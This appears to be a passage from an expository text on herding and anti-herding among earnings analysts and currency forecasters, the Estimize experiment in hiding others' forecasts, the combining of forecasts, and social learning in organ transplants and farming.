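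### Inferring weights from errors

Stock analysts suit this purpose because they forecast companies' quarterly earnings per share, and each company later announces the true figure. Before publishing, an analyst can see the *consensus*, the average of the forecasts already issued, which plays the part of the public belief. Let c be the consensus, with precision τ_c, and let s be the analyst's private signal, with precision τ_i and an independent error. With a flat prior, the best estimate gives the signal a weight of

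h = τ_i/(τ_c + τ_i)

Suppose the analyst actually gives it a weight of k and publishes f = ks + (1 − k)c. Then f − c = k(s − c), so the best estimate, c + h(s − c), equals c + (h/k)(f − c). Subtracting this from f gives the expected forecast error:

expected (f − θ) = (1 − h/k)(f − c)

If the analyst uses the right weight, k equals h and the error is unrelated to the forecast's distance from the consensus. Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, check this with an *orthogonality test*, regressing forecast errors on these distances. The slope is positive if analysts give their own information too much weight and negative if they give it too little.

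For example, suppose the consensus is $1.00, the analyst's signal is $1.20, and the consensus has three times the precision of the signal. The best forecast is $1.05. An analyst who weights the two equally publishes $1.10, which is too high by 5 cents on average, or half the distance between the published forecast and the consensus.

The distance itself is a poor measure of copying, because its average square is

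k²(1/τ_i + 1/τ_c)

How far a forecast typically lies from the consensus depends on the precision of the analyst's private signal as well as the weight given to it. Let the consensus have precision τ_c = 1, and let h be the right weight on private information and k the weight the analyst uses. An analyst with h = 0.5 and k = 0.4 gives private information too little weight, and one with h = 0.1 and k = 0.15 gives it too much. Yet the first is typically further from the consensus, with a standard deviation of 0.57 compared with 0.47. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts with better records and more experience are more likely to issue bold forecasts. Better-informed analysts would be more likely to issue bold forecasts even if everyone used the right weights.

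The orthogonality test does not require the consensus to contain all public information, because an analyst who uses everything they know makes errors that can't be predicted from any of it, including an outdated consensus. Mistakes in the data are a bigger problem. If a database records a forecast 10 cents too high, the forecast error and the distance from the consensus both rise by 10 cents, which pushes the slope up.

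### Earnings analysts

Chen and Jiang applied the test to 1,367,599 quarterly forecasts that 5,306 analysts made for 3,195 companies between 1985 and 2001. They also counted how often a forecast missed the true figure in the same direction as it departed from the consensus, a method less sensitive to bad data. If analysts use the right weights, this should happen half the time.

| Forecasts | Slope | Missed in the direction of departure |
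|---|---|---|
| All | 0.19 | 50.6% |
| Above the consensus | 0.75 | 67.4% |
| Below the consensus | −0.14 | 41.2% |

Overall, analysts gave their private information about 1.2 times the efficient weight. They gave it too much weight when it was more favourable than the consensus and slightly too little when it was less favourable. Chen and Jiang describe the slope of 0.75 as overweighting by 75 percent, but by their formula it implies four times the efficient weight. That seems too large for weights alone to explain. Adding equal optimism to every forecast wouldn't explain it either, because that would shift the whole line up without changing its slope.

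*Who herds?* (Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati, 2006) introduced a related test designed to cope with optimism and industry-wide shocks. The test averages two rates: how often forecasts above the consensus turn out too high, and how often forecasts below it turn out too low. If a recession makes nearly all forecasts too high, the first rate rises and the second falls, so the average changes little. Applied to Chen and Jiang's figures, the test gives 54.3 percent, a clearer sign of overweighting than the pooled figure of 50.6 percent. The pooled figure is lower because most of the forecasts were below the consensus.

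In the example where the consensus is three times as precise as the signal, an analyst who gives the signal twice the efficient weight overshoots two times in three, and one who gives it half the efficient weight does so 41 percent of the time. Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information, and called this anti-herding. Aretz, Naujoks and colleagues (2009), in *Do German security analysts herd?*, used the same method and found the same among German analysts.

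### Overconfidence or incentives

Analysts may overestimate their own precision, as some laboratory participants seemed to, or they may exaggerate on purpose to look well informed or to generate trading. Chen and Jiang tried to separate these explanations by measuring an analyst's ability as the share of forecasts that fall on the same side of the consensus as the true figure. Exaggerating moves a forecast further from the consensus but doesn't change its side, so this measure depends on the analyst's precision and not on the weight the analyst puts on private information.

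Among analysts of similar ability, those with better past records gave their own information more weight, as both explanations predict. Among analysts with similar records, the less able overweighted their own information more. The slope for favourable news was 0.79 higher for an analyst at the 25th percentile of ability than for one at the 75th. Chen and Jiang infer that weaker analysts know they are weak and take risks to stand out. But the same pattern could arise if analysts did not know their own ability and all used the same k, because those with a lower h would then have a higher slope, 1 − h/k, without acting strategically.

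Other results are harder to attribute to ignorance. Analysts shaded their forecasts toward favourable news more when their employer had, or would later have, underwriting business with the company. The shading was weaker early in their careers and close to the announcement, when mistakes were probably more damaging to them. But incentives can also discourage boldness. In the model in *Under weighting of Private Information by Top Analysts*, each of two analysts earns more by being more accurate than the other, and the stronger analyst can be the one who gives private information too little weight.

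### Why other studies find herding

Some studies find herding because they look at other decisions. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied recommendations to buy or sell stocks and found that prices react more strongly when a new recommendation moves away from the consensus than when it moves closer. They take this as a sign that investors know analysts tend to herd. Investors might also react less to moves toward the consensus because they expect analysts who are slow to revise to end up there anyway. Chen and Jiang's results allow for some herding too, since analysts with bad news stayed too close to the consensus.

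Evidence of herding can also depend on which consensus forecasts are compared with. In *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, Allayioti and Garratt used forecasts of nine currencies against the US dollar, by an average of 40 to 50 forecasters per currency, over a period ending in 2024. One test checks whether forecasters who differ from the consensus later revise toward it. This test indicated herding in nearly nine cases in ten when each forecast was compared with the consensus of the same survey round, but in fewer than half when it was compared with the consensus of an earlier round, which forecasters could have seen.

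Ordinary learning can explain the difference. Forecasters should move toward each other's current figures when they first learn them, as the two agronomists usually did. A revision toward the consensus is therefore evidence of herding only if the forecaster already knew that consensus and had chosen to differ from it.

Tests based on forecast errors gave the opposite result. About 77 percent of currency forecasters overshot more than half the time on Bernhardt and colleagues' measure. At the three-month horizon, the regression test found significant anti-herding among 31 to 86 percent of forecasters, depending on the currency, and significant herding among at most 3 percent. However, more than 90 percent of forecasters did worse than a forecast of no change at horizons of up to six months. A forecaster whose private view contains no information should give it no weight, so any weight counts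 as too much, whatever the motive. Allayioti and Garratt therefore attribute most of the differences between forecasters to varied beliefs and noise.

### Hiding other people's forecasts

Da and Huang (2019), in *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds*, studied Estimize, a website where professionals, students and others forecast company earnings. The site records whether a user opened the page with the current consensus and individual forecasts, so Da and Huang could tell whether a forecaster had looked at other people's figures, which researchers usually cannot observe. Their main sample has 38,115 forecasts from March 2012 to March 2015.

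The slope in the orthogonality test was 0.424 for users who had not opened the page and 0.150 for those who had. Users who had not opened the page may never have seen the consensus, so their slope is not evidence that they misjudged it. Those who looked were individually more accurate by about 0.7 cents a share, but the consensus was about 3.8 cents less accurate when everyone had looked than when nobody had. That difference is large, since the median error of the consensus was only 3 cents.

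The Gaussian model predicts this conflict. Suppose a published figure has a precision of 4, and twenty users then each receive an independent signal with a precision of 1. The table shows the results when every user puts the same weight on their own signal and the remaining weight on the published figure.

| Weight on own signal | Error variance of one forecast | Error variance of the twenty forecasts' average |
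|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (best for the individual) | 0.20 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.075 |
| 1 (published figure hidden) | 1.00 | 0.050 |

When users give the published figure a weight of 0.8, all twenty forecasts share most of its error. The average would be most accurate if users gave their own signals a weight of 5/6. Some overconfidence therefore makes the average more accurate, and Da and Huang suggest it may be one reason the Estimize consensus is more accurate than Wall Street analysts' consensus.

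Users who chose to look may have differed from those who did not, for example by having less information of their own. In 2015, Da and Huang therefore worked with Estimize to hide other users' forecasts from randomly chosen users, who could still see the Wall Street consensus. They matched each blind forecast with one made at about the same time by a user who could see both. Seeing others' forecasts again made individual forecasts slightly more accurate, by about 0.2 cents, and reduced their spread by 11 percent.

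The average of the blind forecasts was more accurate for 62 of 103 earnings announcements. Da and Huang report that the probability of this happening by chance is below 0.0001, but a standard binomial calculation gives about 0.02. The result still favours independent forecasts, but less strongly.

In a pilot with 13 companies, users first forecast blind and could then revise after seeing the others' forecasts. The blind average was more accurate for ten companies and less accurate for two, with one tie. The ten improvements total 3.2 cents, but the two losses also total 3.2 cents, mostly because of Gilead.

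Estimize began hiding others' forecasts from all users in November 2015. In the following year, its consensus beat Wall Street's 64 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for the same companies before the experiments. Other changes on the site could have contributed to this improvement, though it also appeared when Da and Huang compared announcements with similar numbers of forecasts.

### The record of combining forecasts

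On Estimize, a simple average worked best when its inputs were independent. Most forecasts that people combine in practice are not independent, but averaging them still helps. *Combining Forecasts*, a 1989 review of more than 200 works, finds almost unanimous agreement that combining forecasts improves accuracy. In a competition that Spyros Makridakis organized in the early 1980s, forecasters applied many methods to 1,001 economic time series. Two ways of combining the methods both did well compared with the individual methods, and the simple average did better than the other. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger had earlier found that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly, and later studies confirmed this.

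The review also reports that Robin Hogarth recommended consulting between 6 and 20 forecasters, while Robert Libby and Roger Blashfield found that most of the improvement came from the first two or three. The earlier formula for equally precise sources with correlated errors is consistent with both. Averaging can reduce the error variance by at most (1 − ρ)σ², from σ² to ρσ², and n forecasts achieve a share of 1 − 1/n of that reduction, whatever the correlation ρ. Two forecasts achieve half of it, three achieve two thirds, six 83 percent and twenty 95 percent.

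These comparisons show that an average usually beats a typical forecast, but not that it uses everything the forecasters know. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* approaches that question with a Gaussian model of events. All the evidence about an event forms a pool whose total is normally distributed with variance 1, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of one part of the pool. If that part is a share δ of the whole and sums to X, the rest has variance 1 − δ, and the forecaster's probability is

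Φ(X/√(1 − δ))

Suppose two forecasters each see 30 percent of the evidence and both give a probability of 0.7. The average is 0.7 however much their evidence overlaps. The combined probability is also 0.7 if they see the same evidence, but it is 0.77 if half of each one's evidence is shared and 0.92 if none is.

Barbara Mellers and colleagues, among others, found that extremizing the average forecast can improve predictions of international events. This fits a model in which group members know different things, although extremizing would also help if each forecaster were too cautious. The success of plain averages in economics fits the same model. For example, the four models that forecast US national product had highly correlated errors, so their forecasts contained little separate information that a plain average could miss.

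### Disagreement as the date approaches

If forecasters began with the same prior, their disagreement should follow a particular course. Suppose each has a private signal with precision τ and an independent error, and that τ grows as the date approaches. Each estimate gives the signal a weight of τ/(τ0 + τ), so the variance of estimates across people is

τ/(τ0 + τ)²

This is zero when nobody has private information, rises until τ equals τ0, and then falls. If people's prior means also vary, independently of their signals and with variance v, that variation adds v[τ0/(τ0 + τ)]², which is largest when τ = 0. The table uses τ0 = 1 and v = 0.5.

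| Precision of private signals | Variance across people, common prior | Variance across people, different priors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Both versions predict that disagreement shrinks in the final stretch. They differ about the distant future, where nobody knows much that others do not.

In 2010, Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann used surveys of US growth and inflation forecasts to study why forecasters disagree. They found that disagreement was greatest at long horizons, where private information has little value, and that differences between individual forecasters persisted over time. They concluded that forecasters disagreed because they had different priors or models, not different information. Disagreement was also greater in recessions, when forecasters seemed to rely more on their priors.

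Allayioti and Garratt's currency forecasts follow a similar pattern. For the pound, the spread of forecasts twelve months ahead was 2.8 times the spread one month ahead. Actual movements over twelve months were about 3.5 times as large as those over one month, so disagreement shrank somewhat more slowly than uncertainty as the horizon shortened.

Persistent differences between individuals are better evidence against a common prior. With a common prior, a forecaster may deviate from the consensus in any month, but the deviations should average zero over time. At the twelve-month horizon, between 33 and 43 percent of forecasters, depending on the currency, had an average deviation that differed significantly from zero at the 10 percent level. Chance would produce about 10 percent. But a forecaster's deviations at this horizon change slowly, so there are far fewer independent observations than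 months, and such tests can find significant differences too often.

Besides different priors, another possible cause is that some forecasters want to stand out, which is easiest when the outcome is far off. Chen and Jiang found that analysts misweight information more at that stage. Survey data alone can't show whether forecasters who habitually publish higher figures believe them.

### Learning from neighbours' choices and harvests

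Forecasters publish their estimates, but in many other settings people see only what others choose. *Herding with Heterogeneous Ability* (De Mel, Munshi and colleagues, 2021) studies how British transplant centres decide whether to accept donated organs. Herding was common, but the information hidden by herding did not substantially increase the number of good organs discarded or bad ones accepted. De Mel and colleagues attribute this partly to large differences in ability between centres, and warn that the losses could be substantial in the United States, where the system is organized differently. In the model, too, choices by better-informed people do more to correct a herd.

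Learning is harder to identify among farmers, because neighbours share soil, weather and prices. If they all start using more fertilizer, they may be learning from one another or responding to the same conditions. Timothy Conley and Christopher Udry addressed this problem in a 2010 study of pineapple growers in Ghana, where the crop was fairly new. They asked which people each farmer talked to about farming, so they could distinguish a farmer's sources of information from people who only farmed nearby.

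They then looked at how farmers responded when one of these contacts had an unexpectedly good or bad harvest. Farmers moved their own fertilizer use toward that of contacts who had done surprisingly well. Beginners responded most, as the model predicts for people with little evidence of their own. Conley and Udry applied the same method to an established crop, about which farmers had little left to learn, and found no such effect. If shared local conditions had caused the result for pineapples, they would probably have caused a similar one for the established crop.

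These farmers could learn both how much fertilizer their contacts used and how well the crop did, so they did not have to infer a hidden signal from choices alone. The study therefore gives good evidence that they learned from each other. It cannot show whether they gave their contacts' results the Bayesian weight, because nobody knows how precise a signal each harvest was.
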